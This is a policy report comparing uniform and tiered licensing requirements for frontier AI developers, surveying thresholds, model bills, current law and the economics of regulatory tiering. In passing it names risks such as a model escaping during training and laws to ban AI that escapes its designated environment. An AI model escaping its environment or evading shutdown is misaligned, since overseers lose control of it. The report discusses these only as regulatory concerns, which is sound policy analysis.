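# Uniform or Tiered Requirements for Frontier AI Licensees

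## What a frontier AI license would require, and how requirements can differ

A frontier AI license is government permission that a developer must have before it trains, keeps, uses or releases one of the most capable AI models. Some bills call it a permit. Banks, airlines, drug makers and power stations already operate under licenses, and since 2023 researchers, AI companies and legislators have debated whether frontier AI developers should too. Anyone who drafts such a law has to choose between uniform and tiered requirements. A uniform regime puts the same duties on every licensee. A tiered regime sorts licensees or models into tiers and adds duties from one tier to the next.

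### Frontier models, FLOP and capability evaluations

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) is an early statement of the licensing idea. Its 24 authors worked at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from very broad data and serve many purposes. The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, and favors more targeted rules for them. It also acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a statute.

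Legislators have mostly dealt with this by counting training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A law might cover models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This figure is a total, although policy documents sometimes expand FLOP as "operations per second", which measures the speed of the hardware.

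Compute is a practical threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, and so know early whether a law will apply. Its weakness, also described in the Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

A capability evaluation removes one of those steps. It tests what a model can do, especially whether it can help cause serious harm. Evaluators might check whether a model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, or whether it can find and exploit software flaws unaided. A negative result proves less than a positive one because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, and because a model's abilities can grow after release. Users found, for example, that some language models solved problems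 better when told to reason step by step. Extra training on specialised data and access to tools such as search engines can also make a model more capable.

### How a license differs from other rules

Safety standards can apply to developers through voluntary commitments, through legal duties that a regulator enforces after the fact, or through a license. Under a voluntary framework, a company writes or signs up to safety practices and faces no legal penalty for dropping them. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024, are voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares them with eight other frameworks as of June 2026.

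A disclosure duty legally requires a developer to publish its safety framework, for example, or to report incidents, and a regulator can fine a developer that fails to do so. But the developer still decides when to release a model. Under a license, it has to wait for the government's consent and can lose that consent later.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified. They also wanted safety standards, evaluation methods and expert regulators in place before strict enforcement began.

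A procedure can function as a license even if it has another name. China requires providers of public-facing generative AI services to complete a "filing" with the cyberspace regulator, and scholars have disagreed about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that firms merely registered their security assessments. Matt Sheehan concluded that officials ran the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise spoke to Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 and found support for Sheehan's reading. Companies gave officials test accounts before launch and sometimes had to retrain the model several times before the regulator accepted it.

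Proposals can usefully be classified by what happens if the government does nothing. Under a true license, the model stays off the market. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act, a US bill from November 2026, would instead let the developer deploy if the government missed its deadline. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more.

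Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that is more favourable to the developer. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only if it persuaded a federal judge and the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Government can block a model under all three designs, but only the license requires the developer to get permission first.

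### Security, governance and assurance duties

The conditions attached to a license fall into three groups, and a law can treat each group differently.

Security duties protect a model from theft and unauthorised access. They mainly cover the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A licensee might have to restrict which employees can access the weights and monitor attempts to copy them outside the company's systems. Weights can spread quickly once they leave a developer's control. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

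Governance duties determine who inside the company is responsible for risk and what the company must tell the regulator. A law could require a named senior officer to sign each risk assessment, or the company to report serious incidents by a deadline. According to CSIS, New York's law sets that deadline at 72 hours, while California's law and the EU's code of practice vary it with the severity of the incident. Such variation does not make a regime tiered, because every covered developer faces the same deadline for an incident of the same severity.

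Assurance means evidence from audits, tests or inspections that the safeguards exist and work. For example, an outside auditor might check each year whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Legislators have found assurance harder to agree on than security. California and New York each removed a mandatory third-party check from their bills before the final text, whereas Illinois kept one.

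A drafter can combine the groups, for instance by requiring every licensee to report incidents and protect its model weights, but only those in the upper tier to undergo an annual audit. The duties that all licensees share form the common floor.

### Entry threshold, tier and license stage

Debates about licensing often run together three choices that a statute can make separately.

The *entry threshold* is the line above which a developer or model needs a license. The *tier* question is whether some licensees have more duties than others. If a law requires a license for every model above 10²⁶ FLOP and adds an audit above 10²⁷, then 10²⁶ is the entry threshold and 10²⁷ is a tier boundary.

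The *license stage* is the activity that needs permission. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a license to deploy a model widely, which they compared to drug approval, from a license to develop one. They gave several reasons why a deployment license might come too late. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and let outside testers try them, which blurs the boundary between development and deployment. A developer may also use a model to produce intellectual property and never intend to release it broadly. Other fields control activities before a product reaches the market. Experimental aircraft in the United States fly under special certificates, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. A license can cover a single activity, such as one training run, or the whole company.

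Stages and tiers are easy to confuse because both lead to different duties at different times. Suppose a developer trains a model in spring, uses it internally over the summer and releases it in autumn. A uniform law with a license for each stage would require this developer, and every other covered developer, to obtain the same three licenses. A tiered law with a single license would require only one, with terms that depend on the developer's tier. A law with three stages and two tiers could need six sets of duties, which is a lot to write and supervise.

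Even a uniform regime needs an entry threshold; otherwise a student who trains a small model on a laptop would need a license. Supporters of uniform rules and supporters of tiers therefore both have to decide what a threshold should measure, though they disagree about how many to set. Some of the laws and drafts below did not create licenses, but each had to specify which models it covered.

| Instrument | Models covered | How the tests combine |
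|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked), interim definition | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data is mainly biological sequences | A separate line for each kind of model |
| California SB 1047, May 2024 text | More than 10²⁶ operations, or performance expected to match such a model from 2024 | Either test is enough |
| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed), main definition | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Both tests must be met |
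| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; the European Commission can also designate models | Compute is enough but not necessary |
| China's draft export controls (October 2026) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Any one test is enough |

The Chinese draft shows that the choice of measure can determine which models are covered. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by October 20, 2026, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 had passed 2 trillion parameters, but a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone would have covered none of them.

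### The legal position in December 2026

Neither the US federal government nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. China requires approval for generative AI services aimed at the public, though mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

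The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies have signed, is voluntary too. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a December 3 meeting to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Washington has also imposed a mandatory restriction through export law. CSIS reports that a June 12 directive blocked non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

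The states with frontier AI laws rely on disclosure, and Illinois also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Several bills in Congress would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to full licensing. It would require government authorisation to develop advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, but it remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The FRONTIER Act relies on audits and reporting, backed by emergency orders. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects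 them to press for frontier safety rules, though the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks, maintain security and report incidents. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Act's text does not mandate third-party evaluations.

China's filing system operates on a much larger scale. The regulator reported 988 completed filings by June 30, 2026, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells compliance services. The count in August 2024 was 190. The system already has a lighter track for applications that simply use a filed model, which need only registration. In 2024 a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that officials were struggling with the volume and were considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk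 models. Administrative workload can therefore push a regulator toward tiers. But the system selects services by their reach and influence on public opinion and has no compute threshold, and the lawyers expected the tests to focus on content control. The system is evidence that a state can run approval before release, but it is much weaker evidence about how to license models that might cause mass harm.

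A second Chinese system may come closer to that purpose. Export controls proposed on October 16 would require companies to get a license before sending the core technology of leading models abroad. In the interim, companies must register such exports. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) repeats this claim without independently verifying it. The controls were still a proposal in mid-November, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

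### Two questions for any design

A tiered regime makes licensing depend on capability evaluations if test results assign the tier. An evaluation that misses a capability can then leave a dangerous model with light requirements. Tiers based on compute or spending avoid this dependence, but compute and spending are cruder indicators of risk. A uniform regime with a compute threshold can require security and incident reporting without first establishing what a model can do.

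A uniform regime may be too strict for weaker models. Rules strict enough for the most dangerous system would apply in full to one that barely crosses the licensing threshold, perhaps from a company with far less money to comply. If legislators relaxed the rules to help that company, the most dangerous system would also face weaker rules.

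## How model bills and licensing proposals set their tiers

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the most detailed attempt to write tiers into a frontier AI licensing law. It is a model bill, a draft that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will introduce it. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy organisation in Washington, announced it in April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and published a replacement without tiers a year later. Four US senators and the advocacy group ControlAI have proposed other kinds of licenses. Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

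### The 2024 model bill's four levels of concern

The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four levels. In *RTFB* (2024), the policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause and quoted its main definitions.

A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and its developer has no duties. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring such a capability. For example, it might turn out somewhat more powerful than its developer expected and speed up work on bioweapons or cyberattacks. A high-concern system either has a capability that could pose major security risks or is at or very near the frontier of AI development, where nobody fully understands the threats yet. The agency would define the top level, "extremely high-concern", after the law passed.

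A developer could not apply these definitions before training, so the bill adds a starting rule based on compute. A system counts as low-concern if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. At or above that figure it is medium-concern, unless it meets the criteria for a higher level. Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's core ideas but thought this threshold was too low.

Crossing the 10²⁴ line makes a system medium concern, which means its developer has to register its plans and keep testing but does not need a permit until the system reaches high concern. Compute therefore determines who must test, and the test results largely determine who needs a license. This makes the bill more dependent on capability evaluations than a law in which tests only decide how heavy a licensee's duties are, because a developer may not need a license at all if the tests miss a dangerous capability.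 The second half of the high-concern definition gives some protection by covering systems near the frontier whatever their scores, but someone has to judge which systems are near enough to count.

### One model's path through the 2024 bill

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose language model, well behind the leading models, with a final training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run is three times the compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model starts in the medium-concern tier.

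Before training a model, the company registers its plan with the agency, stating who will train the model, the most compute they will use, where the training will happen and what the model is for. It also has to give the model's final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. Mowshowitz found this requirement odd, since a model has no scores before training.

Once training begins, the company tests the model every month. The bill sets a threshold of 80% on any one listed benchmark. If the model's best score is 58% in the first month, 73% in the second and 81% in the third, the company must stop training in the third month and report to the agency. The model also becomes high-concern, even if it did badly on every other test.

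An earlier draft set a lower benchmark threshold. Thomas Larsen, who then ran the Center for AI Policy, said the organisation had set it just above the score of Llama 2, then the best open-source model. Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Larsen saw little point in regulating weaker models when anybody could use Llama 2 instead, and he expected that the threshold could rise as better open models appeared. The threshold was therefore based on what was already public, not on a score at which models had been shown to become dangerous. Whether benchmarks are reliable enough to use as legal thresholds is a separate problem.

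At high concern, the company needs four permits:

- The hardware permit covers a particular collection of hardware. A substantial addition requires a new application.
- The training permit covers one system and the features that the company declared for it.
- The weights permit allows the company to possess one particular set of weights.
- The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specific set of users. The company must apply again if it substantially changes either.

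These are license stages, and they apply only from high concern upward. When a model enters that tier by scoring 81%, the company already owns the hardware and holds partly trained weights, and it needs permits for both. A law that borrows this design has to let the company store the weights while it waits for a decision.

Three judges, chosen at random for each application, would have 60 days to decide with help from private technical evaluators. If the company filed its four applications one after another and each panel took the full 60 days, the decisions would take 240 days. The judges could approve an application, reject it, ask for revisions, or attach conditions. The conditions could include outside audits, limits on compute use, liability insurance, and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems. A company that lost could appeal to a standing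 board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz criticized this structure because repeated appeals protect applicants from wrongful refusal, and he was more worried about wrongful approval.

Specialised products such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generators could avoid most of this by filing a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected that a product's use is a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, raised the related problem that a powerful model built for a narrow task might acquire broad capabilities in training.

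The monthly tests also give the company a reason to do badly on purpose. Under the bill, sabotaging a benchmark score to escape scrutiny is only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year plus fines. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. Mowshowitz thought that sabotage should be a felony too. He has a good case, since a company that hides a score of 81% avoids having to ask for a permit.

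The bill gives the least detail about the most dangerous systems. The agency would have 12 months to define "extremely high-concern" and 30 months to write the deployment requirements. It would have to consider, for instance, whether developers have mathematical proofs that a system is robustly aligned (reliably pursues the goals its developers intend) and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz answered no to nearly all of these questions and concluded that the top tier would work as a ban until safety techniques improved. He still wanted the drafters to propose a provisional definition, because nobody can judge the drawbacks of a ban without knowing what it covers.

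### Scored permits and the case for discretion

A company that reaches the high-concern tier knows that it needs permits but not what it must do to get them, because the bill lists factors for the agency to score and lets the agency decide what is good enough. For a training permit, the factors include the model's maximum intended capabilities, the developer's theory of how those capabilities will develop, its plan for halting training if the predictions fail, and protection against the model escaping during training. For a deployment permit, they include evidence of alignment and a plan to monitor the system and shut it down.

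Mowshowitz praised many of these factors but disliked the scoring, because a company would have to assemble expensive resources and raise its score on every factor as far as it could without knowing what would be enough for approval. It could finish a costly model and be unable to release it. He wanted the drafters to turn more of the factors into fixed requirements. Scoring also introduces finer tiers indirectly. One factor for the weights permit is how dangerous the weights are, which suggested to Mowshowitz that the high-concern level should be divided into explicit categories.

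Another factor is the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Mowshowitz warned that officials could use this factor to shut out newcomers or to refuse a permit to someone they disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. Unclear criteria draw complaints even without a licensing law. ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases on "unspecified criteria".

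The tier boundaries could also change, because the agency would review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz pointed out that the agency should also check whether each threshold was still necessary.

A less visible clause would make it easier for the agency to reissue a rule that Congress has struck down. Normally the new rule cannot be substantially the same as the old one, but the bill would count it as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency could try again with 1.2 × 10²⁴. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who drew attention to this clause, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his policy career. Mowshowitz rejected most of Chilson's criticism but agreed about this clause and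 wanted it removed.

Mowshowitz also made the case for discretion, arguing that a determined company can comply with the letter of almost any technical rule and still defeat its purpose. If regulators may not consider whether an applicant is acting in bad faith or unwisely, the rules must be strict enough to contain the worst applicant, and responsible companies must follow them too. Discretion also lets an agency respond to new developments faster than Congress could. He did not trust the bill's process, but he admitted he knew of no better alternative to giving an agency broad authority.

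His argument for discretion resembles the argument for tiers, because both would spare some licensees from rules written for the most dangerous case. Tiers rely on categories that a company can look up in advance, while discretion lets the regulator decide for each applicant. A law could use both by fixing the tier boundaries and minimum duties in its text and letting the regulator add conditions for a particular model. The 2024 bill sets fairly clear initial thresholds for its tiers, but it leaves nearly all of the high-concern duties open. As a result, a company can often tell which tier it is in but not how much it will cost to comply.

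### The 2025 model bill's single class

The Center for AI Policy's next version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, has one covered class. According to the announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025), it applies only to the largest general-purpose systems and exempts both developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications.

A covered developer would hire independent auditors, who would have to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could require further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The bill also sets minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centres.

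The Center for AI Policy said it rewrote the bill to make it easier for Republicans to support, relying more on private auditors and less on government officials and administrative law. This explains the audits better than the missing tiers. The 2025 announcement presents the narrow scope as a way to let innovation continue, but it gives no specific reason for replacing four levels with one class or for choosing $1 billion. On its *Model Legislation* page (2025), the organisation described the new bill as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity, and offered to work with legislators on a compromise or on a single part of the bill. It has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work.

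Under the 2024 bill, a test result could determine whether a developer needed permits at all. Under the 2025 bill, the developer's spending determines that, and the auditors' findings affect only whether the permit is granted. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability could still lead the agency to approve an unsafe model, but it could not exempt the developer from licensing.

The entry threshold exempts weaker models, which is simpler to administer than a set of tiers but makes requirements jump sharply at the boundary. A developer that spends $950 million on training needs no permit, while one that spends $1 billion needs a full audit and the agency's consent. A statute would also have to specify whether the $1 billion refers to one model or to everything a developer trains, and over what period. The FRONTIER Act counts AI development spending over a rolling 36 months, according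 to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

### The Romney framework's limits on release

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that uses tiers for a different purpose. They offered it as a starting point for debate and invited comments until May 17, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

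*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced under that title in the policy archive AGORA, sets a single entry threshold. It applies to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The framework deals only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

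Every covered developer would have the same duties before release, whatever its model's tier. It would notify the oversight body before training, build in safeguards against the four threats, and follow cybersecurity standards that protect the model from theft. It would then undergo an evaluation and obtain a license to deploy. Only the license is tiered, and the tier determines how widely the developer may share the model. A low-risk model could receive a license for open-source release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form.

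This arrangement partly addresses the worry about evaluations. If an evaluator underestimates a model, the developer will still have protected its weights throughout training. But a mistake lasts longest under the most permissive license, because nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them.

To assign a license, evaluators would consider only whether the model has sufficient safeguards against the four threats. Safeguards offer much less protection in an open release because users can remove them with extra training, as Mowshowitz noted when discussing the 2024 model bill. He calculated that open-weight models would fail five of that bill's eight deployment considerations, although the bill forbids automatic decisions about them. A drafter who wants an open-release tier should base it on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

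The framework does not define low risk or set the number of license tiers. It also leaves open who would decide, though the senators listed four candidates: an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

In December 2024 the idea became a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which has since lapsed. The bill kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped the license tiers. A developer would run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The Under Secretary in charge could then open a review of up to 90 days, and could prohibit deployment if the model's risks were not sufficiently mitigated. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

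The bill creates something closer to a veto than a license. It bans the deployment of models that the Under Secretary has prohibited, so a developer could go ahead if the government did nothing, unless later regulations on timing made it wait. Someone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill dropped the framework's tiers and its requirement to get permission first.

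### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a "three-tiered licensing system", but its three licenses cover different activities, not levels of risk.

A developer would need a training license for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector.

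A company that trained a model in its own data centre and built a product with it would need a training license, a compute license and an application license for the same system. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would require the same type of training license as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. In this report's terms, the plan is a uniform regime with several license stages. The regulator could still demand more from a riskier model when judging the developer's plans, but the license categories do not require this.

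A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training license's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute license would therefore cover many facilities that could not train a licensable model alone in a reasonable time. That may be deliberate, since a developer could otherwise spread its training over several smaller sites. The senators' December 2024 bill set its reporting threshold for data centres a thousand times higher, at 10²⁰ operations per second.

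The plan does distinguish between models in two ways. It would automatically approve applications that closely resemble licensed ones, with no significant increase in capability. It would also ban certain systems outright, even below the compute thresholds, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems. An AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The compute thresholds would not help the regulator find small models that are banned, so it would need another way to discover what small models can do.

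### The licensing proposals compared

In the table, "tier" means a level of risk, and ControlAI's licenses count as stages. The December 2024 bill would not create a true license, but the table includes it because it grew out of the Romney framework.

| Proposal | Entry threshold | Number of tiers | Trigger | Who decides | Which duties vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | High concern for permits; registration and testing start at 10²⁴ FLOP | Four levels, with permits from the third upward | Compute at first, then 80% on a listed benchmark, a dangerous capability or closeness to the frontier | The developer runs the monthly tests; panels of three judges rule on permits | Registration, testing, permits and the conditions attached to them |
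| Center for AI Policy, 2025 bill | $1 billion in training spending; narrow AI exempt | One | None above the entry threshold | Auditors certify safeguards; the Frontier AI Administration issues permits | None by tier; the agency can add safeguards case by case |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, plus general-purpose ability or a listed sensitive use | Several license tiers, number not set | Evaluation of safeguards against four threats | An oversight body, with four candidates | How widely the developer may share the model |
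| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, plus general-purpose ability or a listed sensitive purpose | One | None above the entry threshold | The developer runs the evaluation; an Under Secretary of Commerce may block release | None |
| ControlAI plan | 10²⁵ FLOP for training; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for data centres; any application built on a licensed model | One, with three license stages | The activity determines the license | The regulator issues licenses; an AI Security Board sets thresholds | Duties vary by activity, not by risk level |

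## When lighter rules for some licensees are worth having

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for small and large companies. Whether a company has 40 employees or 4,000, someone has to read the law, write the risk plan, build secure storage for the model weights and hire an auditor. The economic case for tiering depends on these fixed costs and on the assumption that a small company can do only a little harm, an assumption that is much less reliable for frontier AI.

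### Fixed costs and company size

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985), an early formal treatment, modelled regulation as a tax on harmful activity. Collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and some firms have better access to a scarce resource such as managerial talent. When larger firms can comply more cheaply for their size, tiered rules can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones (some people gain and nobody loses), but only in certain circumstances.

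Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, gave a simpler version. He split the cost of regulating a firm into a fixed part and a part that grows with the firm. The benefit also grows with size, and it starts from zero because a closed factory emits no pollution to prevent. If both relationships are straight lines, a regulator should exempt a firm when:

size < FC ÷ (β − α)

FC is the fixed cost, α is the extra cost per unit of size, and β is the benefit per unit of size.

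The numbers in this example are invented. A license costs each developer a fixed $30 million a year, plus half a cent per dollar of its annual budget, and prevents expected harm worth two cents per dollar of that budget. The fixed cost is 30% of a $100 million budget but 0.3% of a $10 billion budget.

Regulating the small developer costs $30.5 million and prevents $2 million of harm, a net loss of $28.5 million. Regulating the large one costs $80 million and prevents $200 million of harm, a net gain of $120 million. Under the formula, the break-even budget is $2 billion.

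A uniform rule for these two developers would still produce a net gain of $91.5 million. The legal scholar Richard Pierce, who opposed special treatment for small firms, argued that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. Bradford answered that regulators should seek the greatest net benefit. Here that means exempting the small developer, which would raise the net gain to $120 million.

A regulator can also choose something between full duties and none. Suppose a lighter license costs a flat $3 million and prevents one cent of harm per dollar of a developer's budget. For a developer with a $500 million budget, full duties would produce a net loss of $22.5 million, while the lighter license would produce a net benefit of $2 million. With these numbers, the best law would exempt developers below $300 million, apply the lighter license up to $5.4 billion, and apply full duties above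 that. Bradford made the same general point that intermediate tiers can make it worthwhile to regulate firms too small for the full rules, though some firms will still be too small for any tier.

### When a small developer's model is just as dangerous

The example assumes that a developer with one hundredth of the budget can cause only one hundredth of the expected harm. That assumption is reasonable for a factory's emissions or a company's payroll, but not for AI models, because a copy of a dangerous model does the same damage whoever trained it. A small developer may also have weaker security and fewer safety staff.

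To drop the assumption, suppose that licensing any developer prevents some fixed amount of expected harm each year, in addition to the two cents per dollar. This changes the result quickly:

| Expected harm prevented at any developer, whatever its size | Budget below which an exemption pays | Net result of full duties for the $100 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 billion | Loss of $28.5 million |
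| $15 million | $1 billion | Loss of $13.5 million |
| $28.5 million | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $30 million or more | No budget | Gain of at least $1.5 million |

An expected benefit of $28.5 million from licensing one small company is easy to reach if the worst case is catastrophic. The license only has to lower the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by about 1 in 3,500, compared with about 1 in 35 for a $1 billion disaster. The case for exempting small developers therefore depends heavily on how severe the worst case is and how well the duties work, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

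Bradford concluded that some exemption would be efficient even if small firms cause more than their share of harm, because harm approaches zero as a firm's activity approaches zero. For AI, this justifies an entry threshold but gives no reason to exempt a company that spends $100 million on a powerful model.

His advice on measuring size is more useful here. A regulator should measure something that rises with the benefits of regulation, such as the amount a factory discharges. If that is hard to observe, the regulator can use a closely related quantity instead. A licensing law should therefore set its tiers by how much harm a model could do, and company size is a suitable substitute only if it tracks that harm.

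A small developer might shut down rather than pay to comply. Bradford argued that this alone does not justify an exemption, because the true cost of a rule is the cost of the cheapest response to it. Suppose compliance would cost $30.5 million and prevent $22 million of harm. Those figures alone favour an exemption, but if closing the developer would cost society only $15 million in lost production, society gains by applying the rule and letting the developer close. Firms might also merge, or buy compliance from a contractor that spreads its fixed costs over many clients. Small AI developers could perhaps rent a secure data centre, if the law allowed it. Any such calculation should also count the loss of competition.

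### How companies respond to an exemption

Bradford's basic formula takes each company's size as given. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, let firms choose their output in response to the rules. In his model, every unit of output causes harm, which regulation reduces but does not eliminate. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit. The government can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is, whereas Brock and Evans assumed that the government could observe the firm's type.

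An exemption for output below a threshold splits firms into three groups. The most efficient firms produce above the threshold and comply. Less efficient firms cut their output or hold it down to exactly the threshold. The least efficient firms produce below it, as they would without any law.

If the government raises the exemption line, some firms that used to comply will shrink to escape regulation. They will produce fewer units, but each will do more harm. Suppose a firm would make 100 units under regulation, each causing $1 of harm. If it drops to an exemption line of 40 units and each now causes $2 of harm, total harm falls from $100 to $80. With a line of 60 units, total harm would rise to $120. Since total harm can fall or rise, firms shrinking to avoid a rule does not always mean that the rule has failed.

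A firm that is just indifferent between complying and shrinking saves its compliance costs by shrinking, but loses an equal amount of profit from lost sales. Because these cancel out, compliance costs have little direct bearing on the result, and the net effect of shrinking is the change in harm.

Kaplow proved that the best exemption can be zero, however expensive compliance is. If unregulated output does enough damage, society is better off when a firm that cannot afford the safeguards stops producing. With other values for harm and productivity, an exemption above zero is best. Contrary to a common inference, then, a rule's high cost is not enough to justify exempting small firms.

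A strict frontier AI license could do some good even if no one ever applied for it, because developers might train less capable, and possibly less dangerous, models to stay below its training-compute threshold. It would not reduce the danger if developers instead reached the same capability with less compute.

Fines and lawsuits are also less effective against small companies. Kaplow noted that small firms often lack the money to pay for serious damage and have less reputation to lose, so laws often exempt the firms that most need regulation in advance. A developer worth $200 million could not compensate the victims of a $100 billion disaster.

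### Evidence on compliance costs by company size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024) provides the broadest recent measurement of compliance costs. It estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory work, using descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and wage data from about 1.2 million US workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average share was 1.3% to 3.3%, depending on how broadly regulatory work was defined.

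The compliance burden rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. Midsize firms spent a share of wages on compliance that was about 47% higher than the smallest firms' share and 18% higher than the largest firms' share.

Uniform rules could still be hard on small firms. Many US laws already exempt these firms, and Trebbi and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the exemptions and partly to fixed costs, which large firms spread by hiring specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement explained it. Their measure omits the initial cost of setting up compliance systems and the cost of outside lawyers and auditors. These costs matter for AI licensing because a company may have to build secure facilities and pay for an audit before it earns anything from a model.

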